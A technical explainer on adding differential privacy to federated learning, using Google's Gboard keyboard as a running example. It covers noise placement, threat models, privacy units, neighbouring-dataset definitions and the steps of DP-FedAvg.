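# Differential privacy for the global model in federated learning, and whom it requires you to trust

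## Federated learning, differential privacy and the three places to add noise

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, called clients, which can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only its update, the change it made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). The server averages the updates into a shared global model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

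Differential privacy (DP), introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change the distribution of what an analyst releases. Analysts usually meet that limit by adding random noise. DP suits federated learning because the server works with sums over many clients, and a little noise on a large sum can hide any one client's contribution. Whom the participants have to trust depends on who adds the noise and who sees the updates before it is added.

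### One round on a phone keyboard

A keyboard app that suggests the next word is best trained on what people type on their phones, since chat messages are written very differently from Wikipedia. The text also needs no labelling, because the right answer is the word the user typed next. But it contains passwords, addresses and private messages, which is a good reason for the company not to collect it.

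With federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm from the 2016 paper, one round of training runs like this:

1. The server picks a random set of available phones and sends each one the current parameters, $w_t$. A phone normally makes itself available only while it is charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each phone splits its stored text into small batches. For every batch it works out which way to nudge the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the words the user typed, and takes a small step that way. It may go over the text several times.
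3. Phone $k$ now has parameters $w^k$ of its own. Its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$, which it sends to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to phones with more text, adds the average to $w_t$, and starts the next round from the result.

The repeated local steps in stage 2 made the method practical. Phones have slow uplinks and fairly fast processors, so it makes sense to do more computing per upload. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with repeated steps than with a single step per round.

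*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes a production run for Spanish-language users of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. The model was small, with about 1.3 million parameters. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round, and no phone could take part more than once in 24 hours.

Google has since moved part of this work off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Gboard system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Training then runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, which use hardware isolation so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read their memory. The older system is still easier to learn from, and the mathematics of the noise also applies to the newer one.

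### Why the trained model can still reveal the text

Because the text stays on the phone, the company doesn't need a central store of everything its users type. But the phone's owner can't control the update once it leaves the phone, or the global model it helps to shape.

In their 2016 paper, McMahan and colleagues wrote that "some trust of the server" remained necessary, and gave a simple example in a footnote of what an update can reveal. If the model has one input per word and the phone sends the total gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model) over its text, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user has typed.

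The global model is a separate source of leaks, and it reaches far more people because every phone gets a copy. Each update is meant to make the model more likely to produce what one user typed. If that includes a card number, averaging the update with others weakens its effect on the model but does not remove it. McMahan and Thakurta say that federated learning alone does not directly address this problem, which researchers call memorisation.

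Recent experiments support them. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter language model across three clients. They prompted it with openings from the clients' texts and ran a plagiarism detector on the continuations. On a dialogue task, 3.99% of openings produced a match with some client's data, compared with 3.42% when they trained on the pooled data. Question answering showed the same pattern (2.92% against 2.15%) and summarisation the reverse (0.43% against 0.56%), so federation had no clear benefit. An earlier study had found less memorisation under federated training, but it looked for odd phrases planted in the data, whereas Udsa and colleagues looked at ordinary text.

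Another participant can exploit the same weakness. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five institutions that jointly fine-tuned language models on Chinese legal documents. One institution followed the protocol throughout, then queried the global model for personal details that appeared only in another institution's files and recovered up to 56.6% of them.

These models were trained with three or five clients, far fewer than the keyboard's 6,500 phones, and were thousands of times larger, so the percentages do not apply to the keyboard model. They still show that keeping training data with the clients does not by itself make a model private.

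### The definition of differential privacy

Call the whole training procedure $M$. It involves chance, so running it twice on the same data gives two different models. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two adjacent datasets, identical except that one of them includes a particular participant's data and the other does not. Then $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every such pair and every set $A$ of possible results,

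$$\Pr[M(d)\in A] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in A] + \delta .$$

The inequality applies to any outcome Ana might worry about, such as a keyboard that completes "my card number is" with her digits. If she takes part, the probability of that outcome is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would be without her, plus $\delta$. The inequality also holds with $d$ and $d'$ swapped, so her absence cannot make any outcome much more likely either.

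If the outcome has a 1% chance without Ana's data, then, ignoring $\delta$, her data can raise it to at most 1.1% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.7% with $\varepsilon = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the factor is 148, which is too large to usefully limit a 1% event. But it still keeps a one-in-$10^{16}$ event, such as a model guessing sixteen random digits, very unlikely. This is partly why a fairly large $\varepsilon$ can help against memorisation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats values below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong.

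For such rare events, the important term is $\delta$, which is roughly the probability that the $\varepsilon$ limit fails. It has to be smaller than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of participants. A procedure that publishes the full text of one randomly chosen participant satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/N$, even though it exposes someone every time it runs.

The definition leaves open what "a participant's data" means. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) pointed out that most earlier work on private machine learning hid a single training example. That is too little for a keyboard, where one user supplies thousands of examples and may type the same secret several times. They chose all of one user's data as the privacy unit, which is what the guarantee hides. Federated averaging suits this choice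 because it already reduces each user's data to one update per round.

DP is a worst-case guarantee that holds even against someone who knows every other participant's data and has unlimited computing power. It does not hide patterns shared across the population. If a new slang word spreads through the whole population, DP allows the keyboard to learn it, because the keyboard would do so with or without Ana's data.

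### Sensitivity, Gaussian noise and repeated rounds

To meet the definition, the server first needs to know how far one participant can move the quantity it is about to release. For a function $f$ this is the sensitivity,

$$\Delta = \max_{d,\,d'} \lVert f(d) - f(d') \rVert_2 ,$$

the largest distance between the results on any two adjacent datasets. For a raw sum of updates there is no such maximum, because one phone's update could be arbitrarily long. The remedy is to scale down any update longer than a fixed length $S$, the clip norm. Adding or removing one phone then moves the sum by at most $S$, so $\Delta = S$.

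The Gaussian mechanism releases $f(d)$ plus independent Gaussian noise on every coordinate, with standard deviation $z\Delta$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier. Ponomareva and colleagues quote the standard formula $z = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ below 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $z$ is about 10.6. The noise along any one direction therefore has a standard deviation about ten times the largest change a single phone can make. Ten thousand phones that agree on a direction can move $f(d)$ ten thousand times as far as one can, so the noise masks one phone's contribution but not their combined one.

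Training repeats the noisy sum over many rounds. Each round releases another model that may draw on the same people's text, so the privacy losses accumulate, which the literature calls composition. The basic rule is to add up the epsilons and the deltas from every round. This gives a correct bound, but one that is looser than necessary because it assumes the worst outcome in every round at once.

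*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) proposed a better way to track privacy loss, $\rho$-zCDP (zero-concentrated DP). It requires the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two output distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, to be at most $\rho\alpha$ for every $\alpha$ above 1. A release with Gaussian noise of multiplier $z$ has $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, and the $\rho$ values of successive releases add. For any chosen $\delta$, the total $\rho$ converts to $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$.

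Suppose $z = 10$ and the same phone takes part in 100 rounds. Each round has a privacy loss of $\rho = 0.005$, which converts to $\varepsilon \approx 0.53$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Adding the epsilons for all 100 rounds gives 53, which is a worthless guarantee. Adding the rhos gives 0.5, which converts to $\varepsilon \approx 5.8$ at the same $\delta$. That is about ten times the $\varepsilon$ for one round, because for small $\rho$ the total $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

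The Gboard run above had $\rho = 0.81$, covering all the data on one device. Bun and Steinke show that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "this phone took part" and "it did not" behaves much like a Gaussian with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. If the privacy loss is as large as the guarantee allows, then for an observer who sees every released model and knows everyone else's data, the odds that a given phone took part would typically shift by a factor of about 2.2 ($e^{0.81}$). Larger shifts are possible, but their probability falls rapidly with size.

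The last property is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does later to a protected output weakens the guarantee unless they use the private data again. In federated learning, once the server has added noise to the sum, it can divide by the number of phones, apply any optimiser, and send the new model to millions of devices. Strangers can query that model for years or fine-tune it on their own text, and the original $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ still hold. But an engineer who chooses between two finished models by testing them on users' phones is using private data again, and has to account for that use separately.

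Post-processing covers only what happens after the noise. The same update, seen a moment earlier, has no protection from it at all.

### Central, local and distributed noise

Two groups independently combined federated learning with differential privacy in 2017. At Google, McMahan and colleagues added clipping and Gaussian noise to federated averaging to make the trained model safe to release, with next-word prediction on a phone as their running example. At the software company SAP, Geyer, Klein and Nabi published much the same procedure in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2017). They were worried that other participants could study the models they received and work out that a certain client had taken part, or what its data looked like. In both papers, the server is what Geyer and colleagues called a "trusted curator". It receives the updates without noise, and the privacy guarantee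 applies only after it adds noise.

That is central DP, but the noise can also be added elsewhere. The question of who adds it hardly arises in ordinary training on one server, but NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* notes that deciding who should add the noise, and how, is harder in a federated system. There are three main options.

| | Who adds the noise | What the server sees before there is enough noise | What a client relies on |
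|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | The server, once, to the sum | Every update, or at least their true sum | The server's operator, who must keep the updates secret and really add the noise |
| Local DP | Each client, in full, before sending | Nothing | Its own device |
| Distributed DP | Each client, a small share | Nothing, provided that only the sum becomes visible | A protocol that hides single updates, and other clients who add their shares |

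Local DP gives the client the strongest protection of the three. Its formal definition, given in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2024), compares any two inputs that a single client might have, rather than adjacent datasets as in central DP, and requires the messages the client would send to be almost indistinguishable. A server that receives only these messages cannot weaken the guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. A local guarantee also implies a central one, as the survey *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) observes, since a model built from protected messages is itself protected.

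Fu and colleagues object to classifying systems only by whether the central server is trusted, and their objection is sound when the clients are organisations. A hospital that holds thousands of patients' records on its own server can add noise there to hide each patient, then send the result to a coordinator it does not trust. For the patients, this is central DP with the hospital as the trusted party, and the hospital's own participation may remain visible. Whether noise added by a client provides local DP therefore depends on whose data the noise hides.

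Local DP requires very little trust, but comparing the noise in the two designs shows why people still use central DP. Suppose $n$ phones take part in a round, each with an update clipped to length $S$, and both designs use the noise multiplier $z$.

Under central DP the server adds noise once, with standard deviation $zS$, to the sum. It then divides by $n$ to get the average, and the noise shrinks with it:

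$$\text{central: } \frac{zS}{n}.$$

Under local DP every phone adds noise of standard deviation $zS$ to its own update. Independent noises partly cancel, so the sum of $n$ of them has standard deviation $zS\sqrt{n}$ and not $zSn$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\text{local: } \frac{zS\sqrt{n}}{n} = \frac{zS}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 phones, local DP leaves 100 times as much noise in the average. (Anyone checking this against Geyer and colleagues will find the variance of the central noise given as $z^2S^2/n$, in their own symbols. Their update formula divides noise of variance $z^2S^2$ by $n$, which makes it $z^2S^2/n^2$.)

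With $S = 1$, $z = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and the 1.3 million parameters of the Gboard model, central DP adds noise of 0.0001 to each parameter, which makes a noise vector about 0.11 long. The average of the clipped updates can be at most 1 long, so if the phones broadly agree, the signal is well above the noise. Local DP adds 100 times as much noise, 0.01 per parameter, and the noise vector is over 11 long, more than ten times the largest possible signal. To reduce the noise to the central level, the operator would need $n^2$ phones in every round, or a hundred million.

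The comparison makes local DP look slightly better than it is. The strict local definition has to cover two updates of length $S$ that point in opposite directions. These lie $2S$ apart, which doubles the noise.

Distributed DP tries to keep the total noise as small as in central DP without a trusted server. Each phone adds noise of only $zS/\sqrt{n}$, and the $n$ shares together add noise of $zS$ to the sum, as in the central case. But with $n = 10{,}000$, each phone's share is a hundredth of the noise it would need alone. At $z = 1$, that gives $\rho = 5{,}000$ for a single update, which is no meaningful protection. The design therefore depends on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum to the server, or on an equivalent. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) cautions that distributed and local DP give different guarantees for this reason,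 and that distributed DP typically relies on stronger assumptions.

Ponomareva and colleagues report that usable models are hard to train with local DP in practice, and that operators publish central DP guarantees. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ is a large part of the reason. An operator who wants a working keyboard model from 10,000 phones a round, but cannot hide individual updates from the server, has to ask the phones' owners to let the server see those updates and to trust it to add the noise afterwards.

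## Deciding who must be kept from learning what

Before asking phone owners for that trust, an operator should work out what it covers by listing who might want to know what Ana typed and what each of them could see. Security engineers call such a list a threat model. It has to come before the choice of noise multiplier because the noise the server adds only protects against people who see the data afterwards. An operator who starts from $\varepsilon$ can spend months lowering it from 9 to 1 and still leave every update readable on the server.

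### Where someone could look

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) lists six things an adversary might get hold of: the raw data, the training set made from it, one user's update, the combined updates and partly trained models, the finished model's parameters, and its predictions. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, the guarantee covers everything on this list after the point where the noise is added.

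In the keyboard system, the server adds noise after summing the updates. The differential privacy guarantee therefore covers the models and their suggestions, while the text, training examples and individual updates need another kind of protection. For these, the 2023 guide mainly recommends limiting access to a few trusted administrators or engineers. NIST distinguishes input privacy, which protects this data, from output privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about individuals from the trained model. A complete system needs both, but central DP provides only output privacy.

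These are the main adversaries for the keyboard, assuming that phones send their updates to a server that adds noise in every round.

| Adversary | What it sees | Does central DP cover it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone querying the released model | Its suggestions | Yes | Nothing more for the training data |
| Someone holding its parameters | The whole model, and so every suggestion it could make | Yes, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Nothing more for the training data |
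| A participating client who receives every intermediate model | The model before and after each round, and its own updates | Yes, if the guarantee counts every round | A limit on how often each phone takes part |
| Colluding clients | The same, plus all of one another's updates | Yes, for the other clients' data | Separate defences against poisoning |
| A network eavesdropper | Single updates if the connection is unencrypted; otherwise who connects, when, and how much they send | No | Encryption, and padding if message sizes depend on the data |
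| A network attacker who alters messages | The same, and whatever it can obtain by posing as the server or changing the model in transit | No | Proof of the server's identity and detection of altered messages |
| An honest-but-curious server | Every update before the noise | No | Secure aggregation, a trusted execution environment, or enough noise on the phone |
| A malicious server | Every update, including updates to models it has altered to extract more | No | Noise that the server cannot leave out, or outside checks on the program it runs |
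| An insider, a thief or an authority that obtains the server's data | Whatever the server holds or has stored: updates, exact sums, records of the noise | Only for the noisy models | Short retention, strict access, or a design in which the server never holds single updates |

### People who receive the model

Central DP was designed to protect against people who query or copy the released model. Someone who copies the parameters off a phone learns more about the model than someone who only reads its suggestions, but in both cases the model already contains noise. If the operator kept the model on its own server, it could add noise to the predictions instead, which usually reduces accuracy less as long as it limits the number of queries. This operator can't do that because the keyboard has to work on the phone.

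A participating client sees the intermediate models as well as the finished one. With plain averaging, anyone who subtracts one round's model from the next gets the average update for that round. If the operator added noise only at the end of training, the participants would already have the exact averages. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole sequence of noisy updates as the output, so its guarantee also covers every intermediate model that the phones receive.

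A German model for re-ranking candidate words took 1,170 rounds to train, and no phone took part more than five times, so an attacker would need at least 234 phones to see every version of the model. The differential privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who has that many.

The guarantee also holds if nearly everyone colludes against Ana. Suppose the other 6,499 phones in her round pool their updates and subtract them from the noisy sum. They are left with Ana's update plus all of the server's noise. Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 7, so the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation seven times the length of the longest update she could have sent. The colluders cannot subtract this noise because the server drew it and they don't know its value. If the phones had supplied the noise instead, the colluders could subtract their own shares.

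All of this assumes that the server doesn't help the colluders, because a server that did could give them Ana's update. *No Vandalism* (2024), which proposes a federated system that tolerates some malicious clients, explicitly assumes that the server colludes with none of them.

### People on the network

An eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection would see the same updates as the server. Encryption hides the contents, but anyone watching the traffic can still see the length of an encrypted message and when it was sent (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*). A keyboard update has one number per parameter, so unless the app compresses it, its length is the same whatever Ana typed. But the timing can show that her phone took part, and that affects which kind of guarantee she needs, as explained below.

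An attacker who can change messages is more dangerous than one who can only read them. They could pose as the server and collect updates directly, or send Ana's phone a model designed to make her update more revealing. Noise added by the real server doesn't protect against either attack, because the attacker gets the update before it reaches that server.

### Honest-but-curious and malicious servers

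*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* defines the server adversary as someone with root access to the server, whether by design or through a break-in. An honest-but-curious server can inspect every message it receives but cannot tamper with training, while a malicious one can do both. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks on federated learning, tampering includes altering the parameters sent to clients, changing the model's architecture and distorting the training process.

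These definitions describe what someone does with their access, so one company can fit both. An administrator who reads stored updates out of curiosity is honest-but-curious. If the same administrator installs a modified training program, the server is malicious until the change is discovered. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) allows for this with a threat model taken from an earlier system, Orchard. In that model, the server is honest-but-curious most of the time and occasionally malicious, and a small fraction of the devices may also be malicious. That seems a fair description of a large company, which has good reasons to behave but can expose the updates of 6,500 phones in one malicious round.

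Under plain central DP, both an honest-but-curious server and a malicious one can read Ana's update. The honest-but-curious server still adds the noise, so the guarantee holds against strangers, other clients and anyone who copies the model. A malicious server can secretly leave the noise out, and then central DP no longer covers any row of the table.

The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Xu and colleagues trained two of their models with secure aggregation, assuming an honest-but-curious server. This hid individual updates from the server, but the server still saw their exact sum and had to be trusted to add the noise.

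### What the guarantee takes for granted

The "yes" entries in the table depend on several things that the mathematics assumes and cannot enforce.

1. **Each update reaches the server confidentially.** If anyone else can read it on the way, they see it without noise.
2. **The clip norm really applies.** In the Gboard system, each phone clips its own update before sending it. A phone with modified software could skip this step, but Xu and colleagues note that a misbehaving client does not weaken the guarantee for clients that follow the rules. If the official software uses the wrong norm, everyone's guarantee is wrong.
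3. **The server adds the promised amount of noise in every round**, before anyone else sees the result.
4. **The noise is unpredictable.** Software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the seed is something guessable, such as the time at which the job started, an attacker can generate the same noise and subtract it.
5. **The noise stays secret, even after training ends.** The models are on many phones, and the difference between two successive models gives the noisy sum for that round. Anyone who later finds the noise values or the seed in an old log can use them to recover the exact sum.
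6. **The server releases nothing else computed from the raw updates.** A chart of the exact training loss, a count of clipped updates or a saved copy of the model from before the noise would all be extra outputs that the stated $\varepsilon$ does not cover.

The last assumption is easy to break by accident, because engineers need measurements to see whether training is working. Xu and colleagues sometimes had the server estimate a suitable clip norm from the fraction of phones whose updates were already short enough not to be clipped. They added noise to that count too, and included its privacy loss in the guarantee. They state that they did not include the privacy loss from tuning the training settings or from choosing the final model with tests on users. An engineer or analyst who sees the results of many training runs may therefore learn more than the guarantee for one run allows.

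What the software stores also affects how much a thief could learn. The Gboard implementation keeps track of the noise and applies each round's update to the model without storing the noise-free totals, so the true updates need to exist only briefly and there is less to steal. But the stored noise then needs as much protection as the updates would have, since anyone who has both the noise and the models can work out the totals.

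The calculation of $\varepsilon$ assumes a limit on how often each phone takes part. In Gboard, a timer on the phone enforces that limit, so the phone's owner relies on the phone's software as well as the server.

### Whose data the guarantee hides

Once the operator knows which adversaries matter, it has to choose the privacy unit, which is the amount of data the guarantee should hide from them. The same $\varepsilon$ can give very different protection for different units.

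A single example is too small a unit to protect in a keyboard model. The 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues describes a user who contributes up to 20 examples to a model with example-level $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-24}$. For all 20 together, the guarantee is only $\varepsilon = 40$ and $\delta = 4.7 \times 10^{-6}$, which is close to no guarantee because $e^{40}$ is more than $10^{17}$.

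Some operators protect a unit larger than one example but smaller than all of a user's data, such as everything one person does in a day. According to the same guide, Facebook released figures on its users' movements with $\varepsilon = 2$ per user per day. For someone who appears in the data on 30 days, adding the daily values gives a total of $\varepsilon = 60$.

The unit can also be a whole institution. Hospitals that train a model together might want to hide each hospital's entire contribution, for instance because it reveals how many patients with a certain disease the hospital treats. But DP works by hiding one unit among many, and there may be only five hospitals. In their later guide, on synthetic data, Ponomareva and colleagues say that current methods for fine-tuning language models typically need at least tens of thousands of units, which is much easier to reach with users than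 with hospitals. A group of hospitals therefore usually has to settle for protecting individual patients.

The privacy guarantee for the Gboard models covers a device, meaning all the training data on one phone or tablet. For someone with one phone, this is the same as protecting the user. It is stronger if a couple share a tablet, because it hides both people's text together, and weaker for someone with two devices.

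Suppose Ana types German on a phone and a tablet, and both take part in training. For the German re-ranking model, Xu and colleagues report $\rho = 0.89$ per device, or $\varepsilon = 9.01$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. A standard result called group privacy extends an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee from one unit to $k$ of them:

$$\Pr[M(d)\in A] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in A] + \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} e^{i\varepsilon}\Big)\,\delta .$$

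With $k = 2$, Ana's $\varepsilon$ is 18.02 and her $\delta$ is $(1 + e^{9.01}) \times 10^{-10}$, or about $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$. That $\delta$ exceeds the $1/N$ limit, which is $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ based on Xu and colleagues' estimate of 3.24 million German devices.

Working with $\rho$ avoids this problem. In the worst case, both devices send updates of the maximum length in the same direction, so removing Ana changes the sum by twice as much as removing one device. For Gaussian noise, $\rho$ grows with the square of that change, so Ana's $\rho$ is $4 \times 0.89 = 3.56$. The conversion formula from the previous section then gives $\varepsilon \approx 21.7$ at the original $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$. (The same formula gives 9.9 for one device. The reported 9.01 comes from a tighter calculation.)

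So a guarantee just under the usual limit of ten is well over it for a person with a second device. The odds that Ana took part could typically shift by a factor of about 35, compared with 2.4 for someone with one device. Real updates are unlikely to align so perfectly, but a worst-case guarantee must cover that possibility. The operator could count both devices towards one person's limits, but it would need to know that they belong to the same person, which is itself personal information.

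### What counts as a neighbouring dataset

The two datasets that DP compares can differ in three common ways.

The definition given earlier uses **add-or-remove**, where only one of the two datasets contains Ana's device. This matches the choice an app might offer her, to take part or opt out. It is slightly awkward for training because the two datasets differ in size. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that the size then becomes private too, which complicates the analysis. For example, a server that divides by the exact number of phones would be using a number that depends on whether Ana takes part.

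**Zero-out** avoids this by keeping her place in the dataset and replacing her update with zeros, so the number of phones stays the same. Xu and colleagues use this version, and for practical purposes a given $\varepsilon$ means the same as it does under add-or-remove.

With **replacement**, Ana is in both datasets but with different data. Removing her update changes the sum by at most the clip norm, $S$, but replacing it with one that points the opposite way can change the sum by $2S$:

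$$\Delta_{\text{add-or-remove}} = \Delta_{\text{zero-out}} = S, \qquad \Delta_{\text{replacement}} = 2S .$$

This is the same doubling as in the case of the two devices, and it gives the same numbers. Under replacement, the German model's $\rho$ rises from 0.89 to 3.56, and its $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ rises to about 21.7, although the model and the noise haven't changed. People describe replacement as about twice as strong at a given $\varepsilon$ because the operator needs twice the noise to reach the same $\varepsilon$.

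Which version to use depends on the threat model. A stranger with a copy of the keyboard model may not know whether Ana took part, and add-or-remove limits how much the stranger can learn about that from the model. An adversary who already knows that she took part wants to know what she typed. Replacement fits this case because it compares two possible versions of Ana's data.

Bell-Clark and colleagues chose replacement for this reason. They consider an insider who attacks a Google system that computes statistics from many devices inside protected servers. The insider controls what goes into the computation, and so already knows who is in it. In their example, fake users report using five apps on Android, including Reddit. If the one real user also reports Reddit on Android, an encrypted message between two of the servers is 190 bytes long. If that user reports Reddit on iOS, the server has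 to add a new group and the message is 217 bytes long. The insider can therefore tell from the message's length which kind of phone the real user has.

Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested how much the choice matters in ordinary private training. They replaced one training record with another, chosen to push the model in a different direction, and measured how well an attacker could tell which of the two had been used. The attacker did better than the add-or-remove guarantee seemed to allow, but stayed within the limit calculated for replacement. The mathematics was therefore right, but the add-or-remove figure limits only how well an attacker can tell whether a record was included at all. Pradhan and colleagues warn that most software libraries for DP calculate the add-or-remove figure, which can mislead someone who wants to protect a record's contents.

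Many adversaries in federated learning know who took part. A network eavesdropper may see Ana's phone connect, and a group of hospitals will often announce its members. If the threat model includes anyone like this, the operator should calculate $\varepsilon$ for replacing a record. An add-or-remove guarantee still gives some protection, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. Pradhan and colleagues quote the general conversion, from $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ to $(2\varepsilon, (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$, and show that a direct calculation can give a tighter result.

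### What differential privacy never promises

According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025), DP's basic promise is that taking part does not harm someone more than staying out would have. Even with an honest server and a small $\varepsilon$, people can use the population patterns that DP leaves visible to guess things about Ana. If the keyboard learns that a certain phrase is popular mainly with teenagers, someone who sees her use it may guess her age, whether or not she took part.

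A secret that several people type is also hard to protect. If Ana moves house and ten friends each type her new address, hiding any one friend's data does not hide the address, because the other nine still supply it. For all ten together, the German model's $\rho$ would be $10^2 \times 0.89 = 89$, which is no useful protection. The synthetic-data guide by Ponomareva and colleagues describes a similar case, in which many people paste the same confidential document into a chatbot. The ideal unit to protect would be the secret itself, but nobody has a reliable way to find every secret in a body of text and decide where each one begins and ends.

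Sometimes the private fact is what the model is meant to predict. Cyffers's example is a model that predicts which advertisement a person will click on, trained with a guarantee that covers only the clicks. If the model is accurate, it reveals what the guarantee was meant to hide. Cyffers calls using DP for such a task "privacy-washing".

DP also doesn't stop clients from sabotaging the model. *No Vandalism* describes malicious clients that may plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), reduce the model's accuracy, or disrupt training by sending wrong updates or none. Clipping and noise do limit what one client can achieve in a round. With a noise multiplier of 7, a single phone can push the sum in its chosen direction by at most a seventh of the noise's standard deviation. But if 65 of the 6,500 phones push the same way, they can move it by more than nine standard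 deviations, and they can try again in later rounds. Because the model can learn a new slang word from many users, it can also learn a false one if many attackers submit it. The honest clients' data remains protected during such an attack, but their keyboard's predictions may get worse.

### Is it private if the operator can see the updates?

Researchers disagree about how useful central DP is when the server sees the updates before noise is added. Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, correctly object that it does nothing to stop the server from inferring private information from the updates, and they call client-side noise a safer choice. But their threat model assumes a fully trusted server and some curious clients who try to reconstruct other people's data. Central DP also protects against those clients, with much less noise, so their experiments don't show that a system needs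 client-side noise.

Cyffers worries that researchers choose weaker trust assumptions because they make $\varepsilon$ look smaller. When each client adds noise to its own update, the $\varepsilon$ against people who see only the average is smaller than the $\varepsilon$ against the server, by about the same factor of $\sqrt{n}$ that separated local from central noise earlier. With 6,500 phones, the same algorithm can have an $\varepsilon$ of 80 against the server and about 1 against people who see only the average. Cyffers argues that assumptions about neighbouring datasets and about who sees the output deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of $\varepsilon$.

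If anything, that comparison overstates the privacy of Gboard's design. Its phones add no noise, so no finite $\varepsilon$ holds against a server that sees individual updates. Publishing only the central $\varepsilon$ would make the system look comparable to one whose server never sees an update without noise.

Ponomareva and colleagues defend central DP in the 2023 guide, but they concede that it can be insufficient if the main concern is insiders or data breaches, since these may bypass the noise entirely. If cryptography or protected hardware is strong enough, they would rather use it to hide each phone's update than use local DP, which releases the update with enough noise to make it safe. Nobody needs to see a single phone's update, because it is only used as part of a sum.

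An operator can reasonably call a centrally protected model private with respect to the people who receive it, as long as it also says that the guarantee does not apply to the operator itself. Xu and colleagues come close to saying this when they state that their guarantee is central and that the provider is "trusted to correctly implement the mechanism". But a provider could implement the mechanism correctly and still read every update before adding the noise. For all but the two models trained with secure aggregation, the phones' owners were also trusting the provider not to read their updates.

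## Clipping client updates and adding noise in one round

Phone owners trust the provider to implement a mechanism that takes only a few lines of code. Its basic form, DP-FedAvg, comes from the 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues and changes ordinary federated averaging in four ways. The server picks phones independently at random, each phone limits the length of its update, and the server divides the sum of the updates by a number fixed beforehand, then adds Gaussian noise.

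### The steps of a round

Before training starts, each user $k$ gets a weight $u_k = \min(n_k/\hat n,\,1)$, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on the phone and $\hat n$ is a cap. People who type a lot count for more than people who type little, but only up to the cap. The weights of all users add up to $W$. A round then goes like this:

1. The server makes a separate random draw for every phone and includes it with probability $q$, so the number of phones varies from round to round. With 763,430 users and $q = 0.00655$, the server expects 5,000 phones and usually gets between 4,860 and 5,140.
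2. Each chosen phone trains on its own text and works out its update $\Delta_k$.
3. The phone scales the update to the clip norm $S$:
$$\bar\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2}\right).$$
This shortens a long update without changing its direction. In DP-FedAvg the phone repeats this after every batch, so its copy of the model never moves further than $S$ from the one it received.
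4. The server multiplies each update by its weight, adds them up and divides by $qW$, which is the total weight it expected and not the weight that turned up.
5. The server adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter and applies the result to the model:
$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{qW}\sum_{k} u_k\bar\Delta_k + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma = \frac{zS}{qW}.$$

The random draw in step 1 lowers the privacy loss from each round, because someone studying the model cannot be sure that Ana's phone took part in that round. The fixed divisor in step 4 is easier to overlook, and programmers can easily get it wrong.

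### Why the server divides by a fixed number

An average is normally a sum divided by the number of items in it, so whether Ana's phone is in a round affects both the sum and the number of phones it is divided by.

Suppose 5,000 phones with equal weights send updates of length $S$ in the same direction, and Ana then joins with an update of the same length in the opposite direction. If the server divides by the actual number of phones, the average falls from $S$ to $4{,}999S/5{,}001$, a change of $2S/5{,}001$. If it always divides by 5,000, the change is $S/5{,}000$. Dividing by the actual number therefore requires about twice as much noise.

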